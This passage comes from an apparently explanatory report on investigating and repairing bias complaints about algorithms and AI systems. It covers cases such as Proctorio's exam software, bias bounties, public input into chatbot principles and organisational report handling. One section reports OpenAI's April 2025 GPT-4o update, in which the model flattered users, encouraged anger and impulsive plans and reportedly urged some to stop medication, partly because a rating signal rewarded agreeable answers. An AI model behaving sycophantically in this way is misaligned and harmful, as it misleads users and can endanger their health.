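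Even if the company's reply is accurate, it answers only part of the complaint. Amsterdam's welfare model was biased although its designers had left out gender and nationality. An algorithm could likewise favour a style of writing that is more common among men. GlobeSt's *Women rethink how to be seen on LinkedIn* (2026) reports that the researcher Carol Kulik accepts that LinkedIn did not design its algorithm to suppress any group, but thinks it is probably sensitive to gendered language. Readers may also respond differently to a man's name. If the algorithm promotes posts that attract early reactions, it will amplify the readers' prejudice.

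The women's trials can't separate these explanations. Cornish changed her gender and her wording together, and a user whom Davis calls Michelle changed her name to Michael as well. Most of the trials compared one week with another, and posts vary a lot from week to week. Someone who switches after an unusually bad week will probably see an improvement anyway. A post about posing as a man may itself attract readers. And a woman whose reach rose by 400% has much more reason to post about it than one whose reach stayed the same.

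A better trial would recruit 200 pairs of women with similar followings and choose one woman from each pair by coin toss. She would change only her gender setting for two weeks, the other woman would change nothing, and neither would post about the trial. Both women would then face the same algorithm and the same competition. If the setting makes no difference, the woman who switched should see the bigger rise in about 100 of the 200 pairs.

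That would test LinkedIn's denial fairly directly. A second trial could change names and photographs too, but it would measure the combined effect of the readers and the algorithm. To separate the two, LinkedIn would have to compare the scores its algorithm gives the same post under different names before anyone has read it. Cooper's result is only one case, but it is a reason to recruit enough Black women to analyse their pairs separately.

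### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

During the pandemic, Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam used Proctorio's software to prevent cheating in online exams. The software had to detect a student's face through the webcam before it would show the questions. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". She took exams with a lamp shining in her face. After the university rejected her complaint, she went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives authoritative but non-binding decisions on discrimination.

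The institute's interim decision of December 2022 went in her favour. According to its press release, reprinted as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble. Academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software herself, and European case law allows a person in that position to rely on such general evidence. The institute decided that these facts together justified a presumption of discrimination, which no one had previously established for an algorithm.

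The university's evidence was too weak to rebut the presumption. It cited an outside audit that Proctorio had commissioned but not published. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) notes that the university also had not given the average login time of other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to provide stronger evidence.

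In October 2023 the institute decided that the software had not discriminated against her. The university had now shown that she had no more problems than other students, and that hers had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. Proctorio, describing the records in its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, says she got into each of 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay, when she told a support agent in a chat that her glasses were the problem.

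The institute still ruled partly in her favour. The university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. The institute did not fault the university for not testing the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure and had relied on what Proctorio told it.

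Critics objected that the institute had examined only one student's case instead of the software. They also pointed out that one of the university's own professors had written its statistical evidence, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). Other evidence about the software came from a researcher named Satheesan, who had shown the news site Motherboard that Proctorio's face detection performed identically to a set of openly available models. Those models missed 57% of the Black faces in a test on nearly 11,000 photographs, according to Slashdot's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms To Detect Faces*.

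Both results could be right, because a photograph is checked once, while a student can move closer, change the lighting and try again. A student who has learned to sit with a lamp shining on her face may log in as quickly as anyone else, and login times won't show that extra effort. To test for it, the university would have had to ask students what they did to get through the check, or have matched students log in under the same ordinary lighting.

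The institute said its decision didn't rule out discrimination by the software in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). In February 2025 it decided a case that depended on a pattern across many users, not on what had happened at one person's computer. It ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

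### What a negative finding means

Sometimes the user was simply wrong. If the glasses explain Pocornie's delay, her skin colour didn't cause it, however reasonable her suspicion was.

Investigators who find no bias may also have tested a different claim from the one the user made. Pocornie objected to needing a lamp, but the published evidence was about delays and restarts. The entrepreneur thought that couples who share their money should get the same credit, but the regulator tested whether women and men with similar records got the same credit. Investigators should therefore compare the complaint with the claim they tested, and ask the person who complained whether the two match.

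Finally, a practice can be lawful and still objectionable. New York's regulator cleared the Apple Card but, in the same report, criticised credit scoring for carrying past discrimination into present decisions. A developer can't answer that objection by repeating the test, because the disagreement is about which differences between people should count.

### Who should have to prove it

When only the company has the data, who has the burden of proof can decide the case. Under European discrimination law, the person who complains must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that there was none.

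A 2025 report for the Council of Europe argues that this gives people too little help in cases involving algorithms. People often don't know that an algorithm was involved, and they can't easily compare their treatment with other people's. Some national courts also demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof. The report recommends easing the burden further and letting public equality bodies investigate and sue without first identifying a victim. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that a company's lack of transparency can itself help shift the burden, but only if somebody already suspects discrimination.

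Cases can also take years. A courier named Manjang brought a claim against Uber Eats over its AI checks in October 2021. The company tried to have it struck out, and the tribunal scheduled the final hearing for November 2024, according to the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission. The case ended in a payout before the hearing.

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch institute that heard Pocornie's case, is wary of loosening the standard. In its *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022*, it warns that if the law went further, a person's mere statement that they feel discriminated against might count as a fact, which could weaken the ban on discrimination. The institute was writing about hostile remarks and unpleasant encounters rather than software, but a company accused over an algorithm could make the same argument.

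The institute wants stronger powers to obtain data. When the institute demanded records for its investigation of the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority treated the demand as a request for voluntary cooperation and invoked official secrecy, which caused delays. The institute eventually found that the authority's harsh enforcement had affected people of foreign origin much more often. It therefore presumed discrimination, leaving the authority to defend itself in the individual cases.

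Access to data would settle more disputes than a looser standard of proof would. The company is usually the only party that can run the test, which is a good reason to make it run one but a weaker reason to presume that every complaint is correct. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, treat testing an algorithm and proving discrimination as burdens that courts have to allocate. A court could require the company to run the test once there is fairly modest evidence of bias, and then decide what the results prove.

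A company that tests itself also has an interest in the result. Pocornie's supporters made this complaint about the university. An outside expert could write the analysis and have the company run it, as reporters did with Amsterdam's welfare data. The expert then chooses the comparison, and the company doesn't have to share anyone's personal records.

European data protection law offers individuals a more limited means of checking. A telecommunications company refused an Austrian woman a phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit score. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed her right to an explanation and suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation would be close to a paired test on her own record. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or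 regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

### When nobody can reproduce a report

Because a chatbot's answers vary, a failure to reproduce one may mean very little. If a chatbot gives a demeaning answer to a certain question 2% of the time, a tester who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. After a run of attempts without a single failure, a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence):

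highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts

Fifty clean answers therefore leave room for a rate of about 6%, and 1,000 leave room for 0.3%.

The user's history is harder to deal with. Many chatbots draw on earlier conversations or saved facts about the user, so a tester with a new account is not testing the behaviour the user saw. With the user's permission, the developer can make two copies of the saved history, change one characteristic in the second, such as the sex of the user's partner, and ask the chatbot the same question many times with each copy. If the user would rather not share this private history, the developer should note that nobody has tested the complaint under the conditions in which it arose.

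A useful record of an unreproduced report would contain the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, and the user's account of the harm | An earlier message may have caused the answer, and the output alone may not show why it hurt |
| Date, model version and settings | The developer may have changed the system since |
| Saved history, custom instructions, language and location, if the user agrees | Any of these could have changed the answer |
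| The exact claim tested | Someone else can check whether it matches the complaint |
| Every attempt and its output, including the uneventful ones | Two failed attempts are much weaker evidence than 500 |

The developer should mark the report "not reproduced" rather than "unfounded", and keep the old model version available for a while if possible. When a similar report comes in, a tester can run both sets of prompts together. The person who complained should get a prompt answer, including how many times the tester tried and what they could not recreate. VU Amsterdam successfully defended its software, but it could not justify taking seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint.

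## Changing a model in response to feedback

After a tester confirms a bias, the developer has to decide what to change. A report usually describes what went wrong but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause.

| Repair | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new data | The training data contain too few examples of a group, such as the celebrities whom an image captioner misidentified | It is slow, and somebody has to know what is missing |
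| Correct the labels | People labelled past examples wrongly, as some of Meta's reviewers may have done with Palestinian Arabic | The new labellers may make the same mistakes |
| Change a threshold or rule | The model's scores are usable, but the cut-off rejects too many people from one group | The scores stay biased, and separate cut-offs for different groups may be unlawful |
| Retrain with different weights on the data | The data are adequate, but the model fits the majority best | The gain may not last, as Amsterdam found when it tried its reweighted welfare model on real applicants |
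| Remove an input | Nothing justifies using it in the decision | Other inputs can stand in for it |
| Withdraw the function, or restore an earlier version | The harm is urgent, or no other repair works | Users lose whatever was good about it |

A developer can change a threshold or restore an old version within hours, while collecting data may take months. It often makes sense to start with a quick repair and follow it with a lasting one.

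Some repairs require the developer to identify which group has the problem, and a mistake can do harm. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested methods for reducing bias with people or data grouped in different ways. Some groupings gave much better results than ordinary training, and others gave substantially worse ones. Suppose a model that reads medical scans makes more errors on women, but only because the clinic that treats most of the women has an unusual scanner. Adding scans of women from other clinics to the training data would not help, because the model needs more images from that scanner. A radiographer who reports where the errors happen could keep the developer from making the wrong repair.

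### Merging corrections from outsiders

Most bias bounties end with a description of a problem, which the developer's staff then have to fix. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed one in which participants submit the repair itself. It works for models that predict something with a known right answer, such as whether a person has a job. Each submission has two parts:

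- a rule that picks out a group, such as women over 60
- a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the current system does

Participants have to submit a rule because anyone can collect 50 cases on which a good system happened to fail. They also have to submit a better model because some errors are unavoidable. A face recognition system will do badly on blurred photographs, for instance, but perhaps no model could do better.

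An algorithm then handles the submission in three steps:

1. It runs the old system and the new model on held-out data, which participants have not seen, and compares their errors on the group.
2. If the gain is large enough, it adds the new rule to the front of the system. People in the group now get the new model's prediction, and everyone else gets the old system's.
3. It checks the groups from earlier submissions. If one of them has become noticeably worse off, it adds a rule that sends the group's members back to the earlier version of the system that made the fewest errors on them.

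The third step is necessary because groups overlap. Suppose the system already contains a correction for women, and someone submits a model for people over 60 that makes fewer errors on that group as a whole but more on the women in it. Without the third step, the error rate for women could rise again.

Since only people in the group get different predictions, the effect on the whole system is easy to calculate:

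fall in overall error = group's share of the population × fall in the group's error

If a group makes up 5% of the population and its error rate falls from 20% to 12%, the overall error rate falls by 5% × 8 = 0.4 percentage points. In a population of 10,000, the group has 500 members, and the system makes 60 errors on them instead of 100.

This also limits how many changes can be made. The error rate can't fall below zero, so if every accepted change must lower it by at least 0.4 percentage points, even a system that is wrong about everybody can have at most 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 changes. A system that starts with an error rate of 20% can have at most 50. If the organiser pays in proportion to the gain, the total cost is limited too. At $1,000 per percentage point, bounties for the second system would cost at most $20,000.

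These limits assume the organiser can measure each gain exactly. Held-out data give only an estimate, so Globus-Harris and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that each accepted change achieves at least half the target. This doubles the maximum number of changes in the example to 500.

When the process ends, either the system predicts as well as the available information allows, or no participant can find a large enough improvement. Error rates may still differ a lot between groups, because the method reduces each group's errors without trying to make them equal.

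### Where the guarantee is weak

The method works least well for small groups. With a minimum gain of 0.4 percentage points, a group that makes up less than 0.4% of the population can never qualify, even if the old system was wrong about every member and the new model is right about all of them. A group of 1% would need its error rate to fall by 40 points. Payment in proportion to the gain also puts small groups at a disadvantage, since the same improvement earns ten times as much for a group of 10% as for a group of 1%.

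The promise not to make earlier groups worse also allows some slack. An earlier group's error rate can exceed the lowest rate it has had so far by up to:

permitted rise = minimum gain ÷ group's share of the population

For the group of 5%, that is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 points, as much as the group originally gained. An organiser who wants to protect small groups should check each one separately instead of relying on the guarantee.

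The guarantee also requires a lot of held-out data. The amount grows very fast as the minimum gain shrinks, though it hardly grows with the number of submissions, which is why Globus-Harris and colleagues call it relatively small. For 1,000 submissions, a minimum gain of 0.4 points and 95% confidence, their formula requires more than 10 billion cases. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller set may work well in practice, but without the guarantee.

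The order of submissions can matter too. In an experiment on predicting employment in New York from census data, the researchers introduced the same 11 demographic groups in two different orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

The algorithm can't correct a bias that comes from missing data. If the data include few members of a group, or lack the facts that would predict their outcomes, no submission will lower the group's error rate. So if that rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, developers have good reason to collect new data about the group.

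### Students as bias hunters

In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried a simplified version of the algorithm in a class at the University of Pennsylvania. One of the most successful teams reduced its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 changes. Almost all of the improvement came from the first two, which gave men and women separate models and brought the error rate to 17.0%. The other 13 changes, for groups such as estate agents and retired people, lowered it by another 0.3 percentage points in total.

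*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller trial from spring 2023. In it, 139 students in 45 teams (the abstract says 46) had just over a month to improve a model that predicted people's incomes from census records. They made 6,914 submissions. One team sent 3,137 of these automatically, creating a long queue for everyone else. Only 20 changes, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model.

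Each team also had its own model, which only that team could change. The shared model had a typical error of $17,010, compared with $17,012 for the best team's model. (The paper calls these figures squared errors, but the students' instructions specify root mean squared error, which fits incomes of up to $100,000 much better.) Merging everyone's work therefore produced a slightly more accurate model than any one team did, but the $2 difference is too small to matter in practice.

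The trial gives some evidence that human knowledge helps. Excluding the team that flooded the queue, 25.8% of submissions succeeded when students picked the group by hand, compared with 13.6% when software picked it. The software used fairly simple methods, such as looking for clusters of errors, and current AI might do better.

Students' knowledge also misled them. Many students targeted groups that face pay discrimination, such as women and African Americans. But a group that earns less does not necessarily get worse predictions, because a model can predict low incomes as accurately as high ones. Some students may also have misread the data. All 95 submissions that used hearing loss to define a group picked out people *without* hearing loss, perhaps because the census data use 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no".

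None of these students took part as members of an affected community, and all of them had to build models. A person who knows that a system fails for deaf applicants may not be able to build one. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface where people would mark examples of a problem and software would try to build the rule and the better model. That would make the method much more useful for community reports, but the student trials did not test it.

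### Marking loan decisions as unfair

Judging a single decision takes much less skill than building a model. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such judgements can make a model fairer. They trained a model on past loans from the lender Home Credit to predict which clients would have trouble paying, and so whom to accept or reject. They recruited participants online, seeking people without a background in AI, and gave each 20 minutes.

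In the first study, 58 people chose from 1,000 applications and marked the model's decisions as fair or unfair. Forty-nine of the participants also suggested how much weight the model should give to facts such as income or car ownership. In the second study, 66 people saw 100 applications and could mark decisions as unfair or change the weights. This time, software retrained the model after each response and showed the participant how two measures of fairness had changed.

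When a participant marked a rejection as unfair, the researchers added the application to the training data as an acceptance, and they added acceptances marked as unfair as rejections. The original labels recorded whether a client had trouble paying, but the new ones recorded what a participant thought the lender should have done. Changes to the weights altered how readily the training algorithm used each fact.

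The researchers made a personal model for each participant and a combined model from everyone's feedback. The table shows the combined models before and after feedback. The acceptance ratio is the impact ratio of the least accepted group, so 1 means equality. The average odds difference compares the groups' acceptance rates, separately for people who would repay and people who would not, and 0 means equality.

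| Study and feedback used | Measure | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "unfair" marks | Acceptance ratio | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| First, "unfair" marks | Average odds difference | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Second, "unfair" marks | Acceptance ratio | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| Second, "unfair" marks | Average odds difference | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.34 → 0.39 |
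| Second, marks and weights | Acceptance ratio | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.53 |
| Second, marks and weights | Average odds difference | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.42 |

In the first study, the "unfair" marks made the model slightly fairer on these measures and reduced its accuracy from 66.6% to 65.0%. But the model got worse for all three characteristics on predictive parity, which compares how often the model is right about the people it accepts from each group.

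In the second study, feedback mostly made the combined model less fair by gender and age. When Taka and colleagues also used the weights, the acceptance ratio for gender fell to 0.78 in their results, although they write that it stayed above 0.8. A model that had passed the four-fifths rule from employment law would now fail it. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because the test set contained only 1,000 applications.

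The combined model got worse even though participants could see the fairness measures, perhaps because each person saw only the effect on their own model. On average, the personal models did a little better on age, with an average odds difference of 0.32 instead of 0.34. Many participants also marked the same applications, sometimes in opposite ways, and many felt rushed.

They also disagreed about what fairness means. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 said that everyone should get the same treatment, whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, participants in the second study more than doubled the average weight on owning property. That treats everyone alike, but it may favour older applicants, who have had longer to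 buy a home.

*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that people's changes to the weights helped make loan models fairer. It used a simpler model and applied one fairness measure to one characteristic. Taka and colleagues conclude that marking unfair decisions "seems to work", which fits their first study better than their second.

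They also consider ignoring participants whose feedback makes a model less fair, some of whom might do so on purpose. But they point out that what counts as bad feedback depends on the fairness measure. If a developer discards everyone who lowers the acceptance ratio, the remaining participants can only confirm the definition of fairness the developer had already chosen.

### Public input into a chatbot's principles

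People can also help write the principles that guide a language model's training. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, so that developers need fewer human ratings of individual answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write a constitution. The researchers believed their language model was the first to be fine-tuned on principles from the public.

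They recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.
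3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for agreement across the groups.
4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and trained a model on the result.

The score in the third step was:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

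Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. The score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the 0.723 a statement needed. If group A made up 65% of the participants, about 76% of all participants would have agreed, so the statement would have passed an ordinary vote.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two opinion groups, but it can do little for a community that makes up 2% of participants, because its votes are counted within one of those larger groups. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, though it may still affect them.

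The researchers compared the public's model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ benchmark, and the two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, the public's model was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse to answer.

This shows that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public's principles reduced bias, because the comparison used only one model of each kind and their constitutions differed in many ways. BBQ would also be a poor benchmark for repeating the comparison, because some models now score almost 100% on it.

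Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. When *C3AI* (2025) appeared, nobody had investigated whether a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. Without such a test, people who add a principle to a constitution can't tell whether it changed the model's behaviour. *C3AI* also cites research in which specific principles gave finer control over a model's behaviour than a few general ones. A principle about a particular harm a community has reported may therefore work better than a general instruction to be fair.

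In spring 2025, after a failed update to ChatGPT, OpenAI announced plans to involve the public more. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the chatbot's default behaviour. It argues that one default cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, and in a later post it added a trial phase in which volunteers could test some updates before release.

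Letting users choose a chatbot's personality helps when they disagree about tone, but it does less for people the chatbot describes to others. If a user enjoys jokes about an ethnic group, a chatbot that adapts to that user may produce more of those jokes, and members of the group can't change the user's settings.

### How feedback can add bias

Developers often train chatbots on users' preferences between answers. Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority and prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40. The other 10% prefer B by 90 to 10. If everyone votes once, the share for A is:

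0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

A developer might find that 55% of users prefer answer A, although nine out of ten people in a minority group prefer B. If the developer rewards whichever answer the pooled votes favour, the model may learn to give A almost every time instead of 55% of the time. Collecting more votes from the same mix of users would only make the developer more confident in A.

The group-aware score gives the opposite result. A scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so B wins even though most users prefer A. Neither rule is right for every question. If the answers differ only in length, following the majority is reasonable. If the minority objects because A demeans them, a mild preference among everyone else is a poor reason to choose A. The developer can't tell from votes alone which case applies, and needs to know who voted and why.

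Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons measure whether a user liked an answer, but people may like answers that are bad for them or for someone else.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Such a signal played a part in the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users excessively. This was not bias against a group, but it is relevant here because user feedback helped to cause the problem and then helped to reveal it.

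OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

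Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

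The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Dai and colleagues report complaints that it had urged users to stop taking their medication. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

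Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI noticed the problem because so many people publicly posted about it. OpenAI says that users' feedback contributed to the decision but doesn't say how much. In written complaints, people explained what the model had done and why it was dangerous, which was information the ratings didn't contain.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. A similar rule for bias would let a few well-explained objections from an affected community delay a release that most users liked.

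The rollback removed one faulty update, but complaints about sycophancy continued. For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. One user said ChatGPT had confirmed their every suspicion about a conflict with a colleague, but later decided they had been reading too much into things. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so their collection can't show how common the problem was or whether it had become rarer since April.

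### Turning reports into permanent tests

A fix for bias can be lost when a developer retrains or replaces the model. Software engineers guard against a similar problem with regression tests. They add a test for each fault they fix and run all these tests on every new version. A developer can do the same for bias by turning each confirmed report into a permanent test.

For example, someone might report that an image captioner calls a mosque a "church". The simplest test item is the photograph from the report, and a new version passes if its caption doesn't contain the word "church". It could pass for several reasons even if the problem remains.

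| Why the item passes | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| The developer added this photograph to the training data | The system still captions other mosques as "church" |
| The caption now says "building" | Churches get their proper name and mosques don't |
| The developer blocked the word "church" | Mosques may still get a wrong name, and now churches do too |
| The test checks only English captions | The French caption may still say *église* |
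| The fault occurs only some of the time | The test happened to run on a good attempt |

Most of these failures come from testing one output instead of the problem behind it. A better test would use perhaps 40 photographs each of mosques, synagogues, temples and churches, and measure how often the system names each kind correctly. It would detect captions that had become vague as well as wrong ones. The developer should keep some of the photographs from the staff who train the model and replace some regularly. Otherwise, the staff may gradually fit the system to the test.

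For a chatbot, the test item should be a procedure. If the original report was that the chatbot wrote weaker reference letters for women, developers should have each new version write letters for a fresh set of paired candidates, with new names and jobs. Running one saved prompt once would be too weak a test, because a chatbot's answers vary.

Requiring a perfect result on every item would block even good models. If a model passes each of 500 items 99% of the time, the chance that it passes all 500 in one run is less than 1%, so nearly every release would be blocked. The developer should set a tolerable failure rate for each item in advance, with a stricter limit for severe harms, and run each item enough times to measure its failure rate.

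The developer should also keep the original complaint with the test item. If a later version passes, staff can show its outputs to the person who complained, or to others in the same community, and ask whether the problem is gone. They may find that the scoring rule never captured the complaint. For example, a rule that only rejects "church" would pass "tourist attraction", but a worshipper who objected to the first term may also object to the second.

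## Getting findings acted on inside an organisation

An organisation may confirm a bias and know how to repair it, but still leave it in place. The British Home Office knew that its passport photo checker worked badly for some skin tones and launched it anyway. Somebody inside the organisation needs the time, the authority and a reason to act.

### Why confirmed findings stall

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in testing AI products. Fairness was not part of the job for three of them, who did this work on their own initiative.

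Finding the right people was the first difficulty. Nine of the 12 had reached large numbers of users through crowdsourcing platforms or feedback features inside a product. To reach particular communities, six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users, which don't help when a team knows nobody in the community. One US company with few Asian employees struggled to recruit Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between their countries, whose name is disputed.

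Once practitioners had results, they faced conflicting demands. Five of the 12 said that users' own words helped them persuade colleagues, and one found that bad experiences moved business owners more than statistics did. But all 12 said they needed clear numbers for leadership. One practitioner could not say what percentage of users disliked a recommendation, and a product manager called the practitioner's fuller account "distracting and counterproductive". Data scientists working with the same practitioner wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve a study with a new community, but the company had none because it had never counted those people as users.

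A team can sometimes break that circle by running a paired test, like the one with reference letters. The test gives leadership a percentage, even if only one user complained.

The incentives are harder to change. Eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies put some users' complaints ahead of others. One said that if researchers at a major institute and a user from a community college raised the same sort of concern, the business team would have to put the researchers first. Six worried about publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst outputs they could get and posted them on social media instead of reporting them. All 12 had trouble obtaining demographic information because of privacy and legal concerns. They also worried that users might share other people's photographs during an audit, or that competitors might learn too much about a model.

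These people cared about fairness, and their employers had let them experiment, so an average team probably meets more resistance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, suggests that teams still depend on ordinary user research and customer support for this kind of feedback, and lack a structured way to bring it into their work on AI harms. Interest in user audits has grown, but practitioners are still unsure about procedures, approvals and safeguards. The review includes older studies, so it can't show how much has improved since 2022.

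### A process for handling reports

An organisation should decide in advance who handles a report, how quickly and on what grounds, because otherwise the outcome depends on how persistent a volunteer is.

Each report needs one named owner until it is closed, and following it up has to be part of that person's job. When reports go to a shared inbox, everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with them. The owner has to make sure that somebody either fixes the problem or refuses in writing, but doesn't have to fix it personally.

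The owner also needs a rule that bases severity on what a fault can do to one person. The number of complaints can then raise a report's priority but not lower it. Suppose a company instead investigates a problem only after ten complaints. A fault harms 5% of the people in two communities, and a tenth of those harmed complain. In a community of 20,000, 1,000 people are harmed and 100 complain. In a community of 200, ten are harmed and one complains, so the company never investigates there, although people in both communities faced the same risk.

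The levels and deadlines below are illustrations, which an organisation would adapt to its own product.

| What the fault can do to one person | Example | First step | Time to decide on a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost them their health, income, home or a legal right | A hiring tool rejects people who use a screen reader | Suspend the tool and have people decide | One day |
| Demean them or block a service, with no easy way round | A login check fails to recognise darker faces | Offer another way in | Two weeks |
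| Cause an inconvenience they can easily undo | A video app defaults to the wrong language for some users | Schedule a repair | Three months |

The deadline is for deciding what to do, because some repairs take months. If the owner misses it, the report should go automatically to somebody more senior. Anyone who decides to leave a bias in place should record their name and their reason. Under such a rule, officials might still have launched the passport checker, but one of them would have had to take responsibility for the decision and explain it in writing.

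The owner must be able to delay a release or withdraw a feature, or have direct access to someone who can and who isn't judged on meeting launch dates. Withdrawal also has to be practical. Twitter could drop automatic cropping because users could manage without it, but a welfare office can't stop deciding applications, so it needs a manual procedure ready before it switches a model off.

Finally, the organisation should acknowledge the report within days. It should then send the person who reported the problem a full answer that includes the test results, what the organisation will change, and how to challenge the decision.

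Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing another idea from computer security. People who find a security flaw often keep it private for a fixed period, but will publish it if the company hasn't fixed it by then. Companies would have less to fear from publicity, and users would keep some leverage. This arrangement suits an audit that a company organises, but it would be unreasonable to ask someone whom a system has refused a job to keep quiet about what happened to them.

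### A feedback log for a clinical AI agent

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of linking feedback to action. It describes Hyperscribe, which listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's record. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Canvas Medical, the medical software company that makes Hyperscribe. The study tracked the quality of the records, not bias, but the procedure would work for either.

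Between September and December 2025, clinicians using Hyperscribe sent 107 comments, and the company linked each one to an internal investigation record. One clinician reported that the software had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced the fault to vague instructions for recognising speakers. It rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service better at telling speakers apart. Eight comments concerned this kind of mistake, and only two of them came after the changes.

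Each new version of the software had to pass a test on 823 cases before release, which cost about $3,600 in computing. Twenty clinicians had spent 919 hours writing and checking the scoring criteria. Users still reported problems the test could not detect, such as being unable to stop a recording while it was paused.

The company sorted the results of its investigations into six categories. Its published table gives 19 outcomes:

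| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Explained to the customer that the system was working as designed | 7 |
| Made an improvement | 6 |
| Needed a setting specific to one organisation | 4 |
| Recorded a request for a new feature | 2 |
| Asked the customer for more information | None listed |
| Opened a longer technical investigation | None listed |

Twenty-six of the 107 comments contained praise and needed no investigation. The table accounts for only a minority of the other 81. Several comments may have shared one investigation, but a reader can't tell what happened to those the table leaves out.

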